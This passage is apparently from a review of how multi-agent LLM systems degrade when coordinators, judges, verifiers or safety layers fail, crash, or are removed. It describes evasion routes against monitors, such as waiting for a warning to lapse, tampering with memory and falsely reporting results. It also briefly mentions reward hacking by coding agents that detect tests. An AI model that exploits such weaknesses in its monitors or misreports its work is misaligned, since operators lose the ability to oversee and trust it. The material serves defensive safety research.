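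| AgentNet | 77.3 | 1.6 |
| Internet of Agents | 81.3 | 27.3 |
| PANDA, with a central orchestrator | 74.1 | 71.2 |

Magentic-One had the lowest score without faults, but a faulty worker didn't lower it, probably because every worker could search all of Wikipedia and a healthy one could find whatever the faulty one missed. When each worker could search only half of the pages, its score fell from 30.0 to 6.8. The coordinator could work around a faulty worker only when other workers could do the same job.

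None of these results isolates the effect of losing a coordinator. Laws and Nita-Rotaru report no separate figures for tasks in which the orchestrator crashed, and in MA-Mesh the orchestrator finishes its work before the run begins. Despite the attention coordinators get, the effects of losing one partway through a task are still described mostly in design documents rather than experiments.

PANDA's design is at least specific. As it works, the orchestrator saves its state to another agent. The saved state includes the plan, the finished parts with their results, and the parts still under way. The agent that holds this copy also watches the orchestrator. If the orchestrator stops responding, a replacement continues from the last saved state, so the team doesn't have to start over. (Teams without a leader avoid this particular problem, but they have to agree on a plan first.)

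Laws and Nita-Rotaru also checked a simplified model of PANDA's core protocols with TLC, a program that searches a model's possible states for violations. It confirmed two safety properties: every completed task had an agent assigned for each required skill, and no agent counted itself as a member of a team it wasn't assigned to. It also confirmed a liveness property, that every task eventually completes or fails. A team could satisfy all three properties and still give a wrong answer or carry out a harmful instruction.

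Recovery from a saved state can also repeat actions that should happen only once. Suppose the refund system's coordinator orders a payment and crashes before saving that it did so. Its replacement will find an unpaid refund in the plan and order the payment again. The same thing can happen if the first coordinator was only slow, in which case two coordinators may be giving orders at once. Question-answering tests can't reveal this risk, because repeating a Wikipedia search does almost no harm. PANDA's chain version assigns a number to each reissued piece of work so that agents can discard messages from an outdated chain. A payment service could similarly refuse to pay twice for the same request number, and this check would work no matter which coordinator was in charge.

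## A judge agent that stops checking

In most of the tests with faulty workers, the agent that reviewed their work functioned properly. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) also made the reviewer faulty by instructing it to give verdicts without checking anything. The damage depended on the reviewer's language model, and the stronger model did far worse. Like most studies of faulty critics, this one measured whether teams solved their tasks, not whether they did harm.

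### Fifteen faults in three teams

Jia and colleagues defined 15 types of fault and introduced them in three ways. They rewrote an agent's instructions or the user's request, they changed an agent's output before it reached the next agent, or they misdirected or duplicated messages without changing the text. They tried the faults on MetaGPT and Camel, two of the teams that Huang and colleagues had tested, and on Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables.

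| Team | Task | Solved without faults, GPT-5 | Solved without faults, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Writing short programs | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | Answering questions about tables | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | Shopping on a simulated website | 37.8% | 33.0% |

Newer models have since overtaken both of these, but GPT-5 was clearly the stronger of the two. Because the teams differ so much even without faults, Jia and colleagues compare them by a robustness score:

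robustness score = tasks still solved under the fault ÷ tasks solved without it

Table-Critic with GPT-5 normally solves 348 of its 400 questions. If it still solved 174 of those with a fault, its score would be 50%. Each task ran only once per condition, and a team may fail a task on a second attempt even without a fault, so a score slightly below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the fault did any damage.

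### An instruction to trust the generator

Table-Critic works in a loop. A generator answers the question and writes out its reasoning, a judge decides whether the answer is correct, and a refiner repairs any error the judge finds. Jia and colleagues created a fault they call "blind trust" by telling the judge to trust the generator unconditionally and not to verify its output. They then put errors into the generator's reasoning.

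The robustness score was 6.32% with GPT-5 (about 22 of 348 questions) and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3 (about 221 of 313). Jia and colleagues explain that the GPT-5 judge followed its instructions, while the DeepSeek-V3 judge often ignored them, checked the reasoning and sent it for repair. A third model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the errors for both teams, so it's unlikely that one team got much easier errors. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar with faulty workers.

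DeepSeek-V3's disobedience helped only because the instruction was wrong. A less obedient model is not necessarily a safer judge, because it may also ignore a good instruction, such as an order to compare every payment with the contract.

Two of the paper's supporting figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Jia and colleagues write that the GPT-5 judge accepted faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of "its failed cases". That number is exactly 100 minus 6.32, so it is just the share of questions the team failed, not separate evidence of why it failed them. They also report that "prompt-level" fault tolerance activated in 100% of blind-trust cases, including teams that then solved nothing. They reason that any change to an agent's instructions triggers a response at that level, so the 100% doesn't mean that any agent noticed a problem.

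The test also combines two faults, a judge told not to check and a generator that is always wrong. Telling the judge to trust a working generator would reduce accuracy much less. Suppose a generator gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the judge and refiner correct 89% of those errors when the judge works but only 6% when it trusts blindly. The team's accuracy would fall from about 99% to about 91%. The team would give more than eight times as many wrong answers, but an operator who looked only at overall accuracy might attribute the drop to a run of difficult questions.

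This can happen without an attack on the team. In the refund system, an operator tired of needless revisions might add a line to the critic's instructions saying that the first worker's figures are final. The critic would still return a verdict on every draft, and its verdicts would be right as long as the first worker's figures were right.

### The same loop with a working judge

Other faults in the study left the judge's orders to check intact, which gives some idea of what the judge normally contributes.

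| Fault | Table-Critic | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 6% (GPT-5), 71% (DeepSeek-V3) | 0% |
| One agent has two conflicting roles | 79% (GPT-5), 91% (DeepSeek-V3) | 24% to 32% |
| Faulty plan | Above 89% | As low as 44% |
| Contradictory or vague request | 17% to 41% | At most 14% |
| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | Not tested | Above 93% |

With either model, Table-Critic still solved more than 89% of the questions it had solved without faults when the fault was in the plan, because the judge sent bad work back for repair. MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next without a repair loop, and one planning error could halt the whole run. Under blind trust, MetaGPT and Camel both scored zero.

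Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to the loop. That is plausible, but the two teams also do different work, and a judge can check an answer about a table against the table itself. The low scores for contradictory requests also result partly from the test's design. In one example, orders over $100 get a 10% discount, but the discount may not exceed $5. No program can satisfy both rules, and a judge that has only the contradictory request has no consistent requirements to check the program against.

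The faults in the last row did little damage because ordinary code handled them. MetaGPT discards duplicate messages, breaks loops and delivers to each agent only the messages meant for its role. These filters caught and resolved every such fault, whichever language model the team used. Jia and colleagues couldn't run the test on the other two teams, which have no separate component for passing messages. A filter can recognise a duplicate without interpreting its content, and no instruction can make it accept one. Few of a judge's decisions are that simple, but code should probably handle the ones that are.

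### Late and lenient verifiers

A judge can also do damage by giving its verdicts too late or accepting too much. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated both problems in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*. Three agents worked on small structured tasks, such as splitting a problem into four parts and combining the results. Each result needed a certificate to count as justified.

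When the verifier accepted wrong results with a probability of 0.65, the share of required work that was correct fell from 1.000 to 0.704, but an internal quality score that an operator might watch for early warnings fell only from 0.818 to 0.812. Half of that score measures how much of the work has valid evidence behind it, but a wrong result with a certificate counts as justified. Zhang and colleagues expected this, since they link the score to performance only on the assumption that the verifier is adequate. Each figure comes from just 18 runs, and a small neural network chose the agents' actions from a list, so the result is about the system's bookkeeping, not how language models behave. The result should carry over to any dashboard that counts approvals as evidence of quality.

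In other runs, certificates became available two rounds late. Zhang and colleagues averaged these runs with four other conditions, so the effect of the delay alone is unknown. In principle, it depends on whether the other agents wait. If the refund system holds each payment until the monitor has answered, a slow monitor delays refunds. If it pays first and cancels the payment when the monitor objects, the money may already be gone when a verdict comes two steps late.

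Lenient checking is common even when nobody has injected a fault. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their own work, but they passed many wrong solutions and repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Checking and repair were still well worth having, since accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first attempt and the final one.

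Checks by a separate model can be lenient too. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, built a team of agents to try to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes, with three language models as verifiers. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers. In three of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved a supposed solution that GPT-5.4 rejected, and Gemini called one of the three "mathematically rigorous, complete". No expert has ruled on these attempts, but with Gemini as its only verifier, the system would have announced a solution to the open problem three times.

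### Messages that arrive incomplete

A working verifier can still approve bad work if it receives faulty evidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Messages Go Wrong* on 100 tasks, including website administration, software repair and office work. In their basic team, a worker gathers evidence and passes it to a verifier, and a final agent makes the decision. The researchers disrupted the requests to the worker, the results from its tools, or the evidence it passed on.

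Of the 15,882 faults that took effect in the main experiment, 80.2% ended in task failure. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share varied greatly by type of fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
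| Evidence arrives with its meaning changed | 26.3% |
| Old evidence arrives again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives, or arrives after the deadline | 0% |

Software can detect a missing message, but a message that arrives without a few of its fields can pass as complete. In one example, the worker's report had lost three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it anyway. The agents' final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence didn't support it. This standard is stricter than the usual measure of task success and closer to what safety requires, since a monitor that approves a payment without having received the invoice has failed even if the amount is right.

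Two of the three team structures solved only about 3% of their tasks under these handoff faults, and the third solved 53%. Zhou and colleagues call the third structure "flat", but it is the basic chain with a second line that carries the worker's evidence directly to the final agent. The handoff faults didn't affect that line. When a fault occurred before the two lines split, the extra line made almost no difference.

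The second line also hid the verifier's mistakes. In a follow-up experiment, teams with the second line completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had wrongly accepted bad evidence. In the main experiment, the second line cut the share of runs that failed from about 95% to 32%, but the share that failed silently only fell from 17.6% to 16.6%, so about half of the remaining failures were silent.

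Zhou and colleagues then added a check on the evidence. If a message lacked required content or belonged to another task, the system rejected it and fetched the evidence again. Success rose from 55.6% to 100% when parts were missing and from 50% to 100% when the evidence had the wrong identity attached. The check works only if the replacement evidence is sound. In teams with a single line, the check and other protections rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none of 18 when it also affected the replacements.

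### Why a silent critic is worse than a crashed one

When a critic crashes and a timeout reveals it, the other agents can wait, call a substitute or alert a person, but a silent fault gives them no reason to do any of these.

How long the failure goes unnoticed can matter more than anything else. Suppose the refund system attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year and a working monitor stops 950 of them. If the monitor crashes and the system fails open, but somebody notices within an hour, about 0.1 additional harmful actions take effect on average. If the monitor instead approves everything for three months before anyone notices, nearly 240 additional harmful actions take effect.

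Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Agentic Executions Fail* that silent faults are hard to find in logs. They ran five teams of agents, introduced ten kinds of fault and asked five language models to rank the possible causes from the logs. When a tool had returned an error, the models put the right cause among their top three in 23 to 25 of 25 cases. When a guardrail, a check that blocks forbidden requests, had recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked, they did so in at most one of 25.

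Random guessing would have put the right cause in the top three about seven times. The models did worse than chance because a false "pass" looks just like a genuine one, and they usually concluded that nothing was wrong. Giving them the log of a fault-free run of the same task didn't help, since the guardrail may correctly record "pass" there too. To recognise the fault, a reader has to work out independently whether the guardrail should have blocked the request.

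It's easier to test the critic directly by giving it work known to be wrong. If a critic normally catches 95% of errors and its misses are independent, it would miss two planted errors in a row only once in 400 times, so two misses in a row are good grounds for suspicion. The planted errors have to resemble ordinary work, or the critic may catch them and still approve everything else.

A crash has its advantage only if the surrounding software reports it as a crash. In Xu and colleagues' proof search, all three verifiers had to approve an attempt, and the software recorded any technical failure as a refusal. Claude Opus 4.7, the third verifier, returned an unreadable answer or an error in ten of the twelve cases, so those ten could not be approved however good the proof was. The runs finished normally, and their results did not show that a verifier had failed. The design kept its safety property,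 since it never accepted an unchecked proof, but it lost liveness without anyone noticing.

The missing verdicts also meant the system had less protection than it was designed to provide. Claude gave no verdict in ten of the twelve cases, so GPT-5.4 must have given the only genuine rejection in at least one of the three that Gemini approved. Xu and colleagues recommend recording "no verdict" separately from "rejected". The software could then still block the proof while alerting the operators that a verifier was down.

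Besides treating failures as rejections, the system kept a library of useful intermediate results that it extracted from reviews as well as from proofs. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One review had shown that an argument's own equation led to a different number from the one claimed, and the library stored that number as a standalone result. About 12% of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one result of this kind. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this made any proof go wrong, but it shows that a critic's output can do damage even when its verdict is right, if other agents reuse the text without its context.

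### Warnings that nobody acts on

A critic may also report a problem to agents that ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, using a language model to trace each failure to its origin. In 72% of the runs, something in the record already contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents did nothing about it in 88% of these cases.

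An agent or tool explicitly flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Warnings may still have saved other runs, since Wang and colleagues selected only runs that failed. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, likewise found that a critic's warning protects little unless it halts the run.

Of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, the team with a central orchestrator, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter shut down the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A timeout could have caught the shutdown, but anyone who received only the answer could not have detected it.

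Halting a run prevents further damage, but the team still has to remove the error before resuming the run. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

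## Removing safety layers one at a time

Most experiments with faulty workers and critics counted correct answers. Four recent studies instead removed safety layers from working systems and counted harmful responses, broken rules or successful attacks. Some removals made almost no difference, while others raised an attack's success rate from zero to 97%. Much of this difference depended on whether another part of the system did the same job as the missing layer.

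### Three tiers of medical reviewers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a team that screens medical requests roughly as a hospital handles patients, with nurses and general doctors passing difficult cases up to specialists. All the reviewers are general-purpose language models with different instructions. A case goes through five steps:

1. A recruiter agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist, a cardiologist or an ethicist.
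2. A router assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 screens cases quickly and has up to three agents, tier 2 reviews them in depth and has up to two, and tier 3 settles the hardest ones with a single agent.
3. The agents in the lowest tier discuss the case. Each reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and whether it wants to escalate.
4. If any agent in the tier wants to escalate, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with feedback. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the cases it received this way, and tier 3 accepted 70%.
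5. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives the verdict.

To measure what each tier contributed, Kim and colleagues removed the tiers one at a time and tested the team on MedSafetyBench, a set of medical requests that a model should refuse, such as breaching a patient's confidentiality. Safety fell most without tier 1, less without tier 2 and least without tier 3. They conclude that tier 1 is a vital first line of defence.

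However, removing tier 1 meant removing three agents, while removing tier 3 meant removing only one. The escalation rules complicate the comparison further. In the published algorithm, a case starts at the lowest tier that has any agents, and escalation ends if the next tier is empty. With tier 2 gone, the tier 3 agent is still there, but no case can reach it. If the removals followed this algorithm and every tier started with its full number of agents, the final agent received this many opinions:

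| Tier removed | Opinions on each case |
|---|---|
| None | 3, 5 or 6, depending on escalation |
| Tier 3 | 3 or 5 |
| Tier 2 | 3 |
| Tier 1 | 2 or 3 |

The fewer opinions were left, the more safety the team lost, so the number of reviewers could explain the whole ranking.

Two other tests give better evidence that the first tier matters. When Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same role, a team of tier 1 screeners did better than a team of tier 3 consultants. Putting the strongest model in tier 1 and the weakest in tier 3 worked almost as well as using the strongest model everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. This makes sense because a dangerous request that tier 1 misclassifies as harmless never reaches the specialists.

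The paper is inconsistent about whether a high MedSafetyBench score is good. Kim and colleagues define it in both the main text and the appendix as a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, where lower is safer. Yet they mark the highest scores as the best and call a rise from 4.81 to 4.93 an improvement. They probably reversed the scale without saying so, since they report reversing the scale of another benchmark. Otherwise, the score of 4.83 that OpenAI's o3 model received on its own would mean it went along with nearly every unethical request.

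If higher scores are better, the tiers added little on this benchmark. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used in the removal tests, a single agent scored 4.74, the full team scored 4.88, and a single agent told to reason step by step scored 4.90. Removing tiers may have done little damage simply because the underlying model already refuses most of these requests.

Kim and colleagues also replaced some reviewers with agents instructed to rate risks as low, justify doing nothing and avoid escalating. The tiered team's safety declined steadily as the share of these agents rose, but it stayed above that of two other medical teams under the same pressure. The tiered team also scored higher than both without any faulty agents, so the result doesn't show that it lost less safety. Its escalation rule should help, since one honest agent in a tier is enough to send a case upwards, but this protection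 fails if a faulty agent in the next tier sends the case back. A faulty router or final agent could do more damage because they handle every case.

### When a team is less safe than one agent

Removing a safety layer did much more harm in *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system that saves battery on Android phones by adjusting 18 settings, from screen brightness to mobile data. The system divides the work between four agents. The first works out what the user is doing, the second proposes new settings, and the third checks and applies them. The fourth, which is ordinary code, notices when the user changes a setting back.

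The checking agent applies a set of rules written in formal logic. One rule is

(navigation app in use) → [π](location accuracy ≥ 3)

Here π is the proposed set of changes, and [π] means "after carrying out π". The rule requires a phone in use for navigation to still have its most accurate location setting after any changes. If a proposal breaks a rule, the agent replaces it with the nearest permitted value or rejects it. Breaking a rule would mostly cause mild harm, but each rule is close to a safety property in the formal sense, because a given action either breaks it or doesn't.

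| Version | Actions that broke a rule | Settings that matched what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Team without the rule layer | 17.0% | 79.9% |
| Single agent | 12.5% | 52.1% |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 1.2% | 63.5% |
| Android's own battery saver | 0.8% | 48.3% |

Without the rule layer, the team broke rules 28 times as often. Violations were most common during video meetings, where 28.6% of actions broke a rule, and navigation, where 23.4% did. The settings still matched users' wishes almost as well as before, so an operator who watched only that measure would hardly notice that the rule layer was missing.

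More surprisingly, the unchecked team broke rules more often than a single agent running on the same model. Feng and colleagues explain that the single agent was less capable and therefore less systematically unsafe, whereas the team was good at finding ways to save power, including forbidden ones. This is plausible, but the single agent saved more of the phone's energy than the full team did (48.4% compared with 38.8%), partly by switching off location services and forcing the screen to minimum brightness. The measure may also favour the single agent. It is the share of actions that break rules, so an agent that makes many harmless changes can break more rules in total and still have a lower rate. The single agent also had no memory of users' preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork.

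The same thing could easily happen elsewhere, because people often give a system more freedom when it has a safety check. A retailer might let one agent refund up to €50 on its own, but let a team refund up to €5,000 because a monitor approves every payment. If the retailer removes the monitor but keeps the €5,000 limit, the team can do far more damage than the single agent could.

With PowerLens's figures, the rule layer needs to catch only about 26% of violations to make the team as safe as the single agent, since 17.0% × (1 − 0.26) is about 12.5%. It caught 96.5%. If the layer were switched off at random times and the team kept going, the team would still be safer on average than the single agent as long as the layer was off less than about 73% of the time. During each outage, however, the team would be about a third more likely than the single agent to break a rule on any given action.

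Feng and colleagues describe the rule layer as giving deterministic guarantees, but a language model reads the rules and decides whether each action complies. They rejected one candidate model, GPT-4o-mini, because it applied the rules for the wrong type of app. The model they chose worked well in every test, like the Inspector that repaired Huang and colleagues' teams, so the experiments didn't test what a faulty rule checker would do. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce the location rule once the system had identified the app.

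In another test, the agent proposing changes had reckless instructions. Without rules, 24.5% of actions were violations. The absolute rules, such as the one on navigation, reduced this to 7.9%, and rules that depend on the user's current activity reduced it to 1.6%. A rule layer that lost only its activity rules would therefore still give substantial protection.

### One removal that disabled two defences

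Many agents now work unattended for long periods. A person sets a goal, and the agent repeatedly finds tasks, carries them out, checks the results and saves notes for later. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* that ordinary safeguards start afresh with every task, so an attacker can spread an attack over several tasks that each look harmless. Their system, LoopHarness, adds five modules that keep their records from one task to the next. They tested it on a single agent, but the way its modules depend on one another is also relevant to teams of agents.

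The researchers matched each module with one category of attack and ran 200 attacks per category. With all five modules in place, only one of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed 96.9% of its ordinary target tasks. They then removed each module in turn.

| Module | What it does | Attack it should stop | Success without the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake check | Admits only authorised tasks | Work without valid permission | 97.5% |
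| Memory guard | Detects tampering with saved notes | Tampered memory | 96.0% |
| Arbiter | Compares claimed results with recorded actions | False reports of results | 97.5% |
| Risk record | Remembers evidence of an attack | Waiting for a warning to lapse | 97.0% |
| Governor | Enforces limits on risky and repeated actions | Repeating completed work | 97.0% |

Wu and colleagues predicted that removing a module would expose the agent only to the category of attack that module was meant to stop. This held for four of the five modules. Removing the fifth, the governor, also exposed the agent to a second category. Attackers who waited for a warning to lapse now succeeded 97% of the time, even though the risk record was still working.

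The risk record only stores a number, which the governor compares with a threshold before each sensitive task. If the number is too high, the governor blocks the task. Without the governor, the risk record still held the right number, but no module acted on it. In Arora and Kulkarni's terms, this is a detector whose signal no action waits for. The dependency is one-way, since the governor still stopped repeated work without the risk record.

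An engineer could predict this from the design documents by listing which modules act on each module's output, then working out what happens if each of those is missing. Finding such dependencies by experiment alone is slow, because five modules can be present or absent in 32 combinations. The experiment covered seven: all five modules present, all five absent, and each of the five single removals. It didn't test any pair of missing modules.

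The near-total losses are also largely due to the choice of attacks. In all five categories, the harmful step looks like an ordinary task, so an agent without the right module carries it out about as reliably as any other task. Wu and colleagues also tested attacks that leave visible traces within a single task, and the ordinary safeguards alone kept the success rate of those attacks to 6.2%. They ran each experiment once, with one combination of models. The results show that these modules don't back one another up against attacks aimed at a single module, but the results can't be used to predict how often attacks would succeed in practice.

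Averages across the five attack categories can also be misleading. Removing any module except the governor raises the overall attack success rate only to between 19% and 20%, because attacks in four of the categories still fail. But an attacker who finds out which module is missing can concentrate on the fifth.

### How a fading warning suddenly stops working

A layer can also lose its effect without being removed. Wu and colleagues tested a version of the risk record in which the stored number falls by 30% after every round without new evidence. If evidence of an attack sets the number to 0.8, it falls to 0.56 after one round and 0.392 after two. The governor blocks sensitive tasks only while the number is 0.5 or more. In the experiment, it blocked every attack it met after one round and none after two, so the attacks' success rate rose from 0% to 97%. The loss of safety was sudden, although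 the number fell gradually, because the governor applies a fixed threshold. To prevent this, the full system never lets the number fall once one of its fixed rules has detected a violation.

Wu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions:

B + m − 1 + m/δ

*B* is the number of suspicious actions at which the governor halts the agent, *m* is the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round, and *δ* is the lowest probability that the arbiter catches a round containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules can't recognise. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8, however long the agent runs. If *δ* falls to 0.05, the limit rises to 44, and if the arbiter approves everything, there is no limit. Removing the governor also removes the limit that *B*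 sets. The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through a single gate and that nothing can reset the governor's count.

Wu and colleagues weakened the arbiter by replacing its independent model with the same model that was doing the work. Safety held against these attacks, whose success rate stayed at 0.1%. Liveness fell, with the agent completing 92.9% of its ordinary target tasks instead of 96.9%, mostly because the arbiter halted harmless work. Safety may have held because the terms with *B* don't depend on any language model.

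### Keeping safety while losing the work

An attacker can use a permanent warning against the system. In a further test by Wu and colleagues, the attacker tried only to trigger such a warning. The full system failed closed, and nothing could reopen it. The agent took no forbidden action, but no run completed all of its tasks, whereas every run with only the ordinary safeguards did.

It also recorded no alert for its operators in any of these runs. Operators who checked would find the agent running and no attacks, so they would notice the failure only when someone asked why the work wasn't finished. They might then switch off the risk record to get the agent working, which would let in the attacks the record was meant to stop.

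Wu and colleagues recommend that an authorised person should be able to investigate a warning and then clear it for a specific kind of task. They also warn that halting and escalating helps only if somebody is available to respond. The clearance needs protection, because an attacker who could forge it would no longer have to wait for the warning to lapse.

### Layers that partly cover for one another

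Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, tested layers that overlap more, and they did so mainly on teams of agents. Their system has three layers:

- The local guard works inside each agent. It uses a language model to look for malicious instructions in users' messages and tool results, and for sensitive actions that the user didn't ask for.
- The fixed checks are ordinary code. They verify that a message follows a permitted route, has the right format and stays within the agents' declared capabilities.
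- The content checks use a language model to compare messages with a written description of each agent's role.

When a check finds a problem, the system can block the action, ask the user to confirm it, or give the agent feedback. If several checks disagree, the system applies the strictest response.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agents' model. More than a third of the attacks come from OverThink, where the attacker only makes the model spend computing time on unnecessary reasoning. The last column therefore excludes OverThink and averages the other five benchmarks, weighted by their number of attacks.

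| Layers in place | All six benchmarks | Without OverThink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 23.0% |
| All three | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| No local guard | 22.0% | 15.1% |
| No content checks | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| No fixed checks | 5.1% | 7.9% |

Removing the local guard raised the attack success rate the most, by 17.2 percentage points on average across all six benchmarks. Much of that increase came from OverThink, and without it the average increase was 7.7 points. Removing the content checks raised the rate by 2.9 points across all six benchmarks and by 4.4 points without OverThink.

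The effect of a removal varied a great deal between kinds of attack:

| Aim of the attack | All three layers | No local guard | No content checks | Neither of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasting computing time | 0.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 33.4% |
| Spreading instructions between agents | 11.0% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Leaking private information | 5.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 22.8% |

Only the local guard prevented wasted computing, so removing it left no protection against that attack. Only the content checks helped stop instructions from spreading between agents. Each layer partly made up for the loss of the other against leaks. Removing the content checks about doubled the leak rate, but the local guard kept it from doubling again. The same system can therefore lose protection completely against one attack and gradually against another, and an average across attacks doesn't show either pattern.

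Content checks can catch what the other layers miss. In one of Kachuee and colleagues' examples, a team working on a quiz for one student received a request that would have opened every student's individual record. The local guard allowed it, and the message had a permitted route and format, but the content checks blocked it because the request went beyond the agent's role.

Removing MAS-Guard's fixed checks raised the attack success rate by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, so the checks appear to add almost no protection here. Fixed rules were central to the protection in LoopHarness because they check who authorised a task and whether its claimed result matches the recorded actions. MAS-Guard's fixed checks mostly cover routes and formats, and most of these attacks use permitted routes and valid formats.

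Both language-model layers in MAS-Guard run on Gemma 4, so a fault in that model could disable them together. That would leave only the fixed checks, which on their own let 26.4% of attacks succeed, almost as many as succeed with no layers. Kachuee and colleagues assume that the software coordinating the agents is trustworthy, so their results don't cover cases where an attacker has taken it over.

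### What determines the size of the loss

Raw percentages from such different tests aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is the share of a system's total protection that remains after a removal:

protection remaining = (rate with no layers − rate after the removal) ÷ (rate with no layers − rate with all layers)

Across all six benchmarks, MAS-Guard keeps about 23% of its protection without the local guard, calculated as (27.1 − 22.0) ÷ (27.1 − 4.8). It keeps 87% without the content checks and 99% without the fixed checks. When a module is removed from LoopHarness, the system keeps about 0% of its protection against the attack that matches that module.

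| System | Loss after removing a layer | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered medical team | Small | The remaining reviewers and the underlying model refuse most bad requests anyway |
| MAS-Guard | From negligible to severe | The layers cover for one another against some attacks but not others |
| PowerLens | Severe | Only one layer checks actions before they take effect |
| LoopHarness | Almost total for the matching attack | Each attack needs one particular module to stop it |

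None of these results show graceful degradation in Herlihy and Wing's sense, even where the loss was small, because nobody specified in advance what a team without tier 1, or an agent without its governor, must still guarantee. The rates also come from systems with a layer missing, and most of the experiments didn't test a layer that stays in place but fails silently. The closest examples of silent failure were the medical reviewers that played down risk and the arbiter that shared its model with the worker. Both did limited damage, but other checks were still working properly in each case.

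### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture that Yu and colleagues recommend could keep some safety guarantees even when the most capable part of a system fails. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one that can override it. In a typical version, a switch checks before each step whether the complex controller's command would leave the system in a state from which the simple controller could still bring it to safety. If so, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

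Suppose a complex program drives a car, and a switch can hand control to a simple controller that only brakes in a straight line. If braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the switch checks the road ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the switch must hand over while a stationary obstacle is still at least 42 metres ahead, plus some allowance for delays. However complicated the driving program is, engineers need to verify only the brakes, the switch and the sensors that measure the distance.

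While the switch works, the complex controller can fail in almost any way and the car still stops in time. If the switch crashes, the car is safe only if every command has to pass through the switch and the brakes apply when the switch stops sending signals.

A simple controller for PowerLens is easy to find, because Android already has a battery saver. The battery saver breaks a rule in 0.8% of its actions, compared with 17.0% for PowerLens without its rule layer. Switching to it when that layer fails would therefore be far safer, though it would save much less energy. Leaving the settings alone would often work too. For the refund system, the simple controller could hold all payments and queue them for a person.

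Neither would help after an irreversible mistake, so the switch has to act before an action takes effect. This requires a single gate for irreversible actions, similar to Wu and colleagues', that no agent can bypass.

The switch's decision also can't depend on an unverified language model. PowerLens fails this condition because a language model applies its rules. MAS-Guard's fixed checks meet it, but they stopped few attacks on their own. LoopHarness's governor comes closest, since it counts violations that fixed rules can detect and halts the agent when there are too many. But fixed rules can't detect a payment that follows all of them but isn't what the operator intended.

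Yu and colleagues call the use of such designs for language-model agents an open question because these agents tend to fail through mistaken reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. A car's distance from an obstacle is easy to measure, but there is no comparable measure of how close a conversation is to revealing a secret or a diagnosis is to harming a patient. Simplex is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on payments, access and physical movement than to judging advice.

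In a team, the switch would also have to keep one record for all the agents. Suppose the retailer requires human approval for refunds totalling more than €100 to any one customer. If three agents each refund the same customer €80 without approval, together they break the rule, but a separate switch for each agent would allow every refund. Wu and colleagues leave extending LoopHarness to teams for future work.

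## How misconduct spreads after a check lets it through

When a broken critic starts working again, it stops approving new mistakes, but the work it approved while broken remains. Other agents may have copied that work or taken it as a sign of what is allowed. A system with nonmasking tolerance eventually behaves correctly again after its faults stop. Recent experiments with coding agents suggest that repairing the critic doesn't always restore correct behavior. Most of these experiments measure whether agents break an explicit rule, which is closer to a safety property than task accuracy is, although breaking the rule harmed nobody.

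### A test that only a cheat can pass

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this behaviour spreads, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

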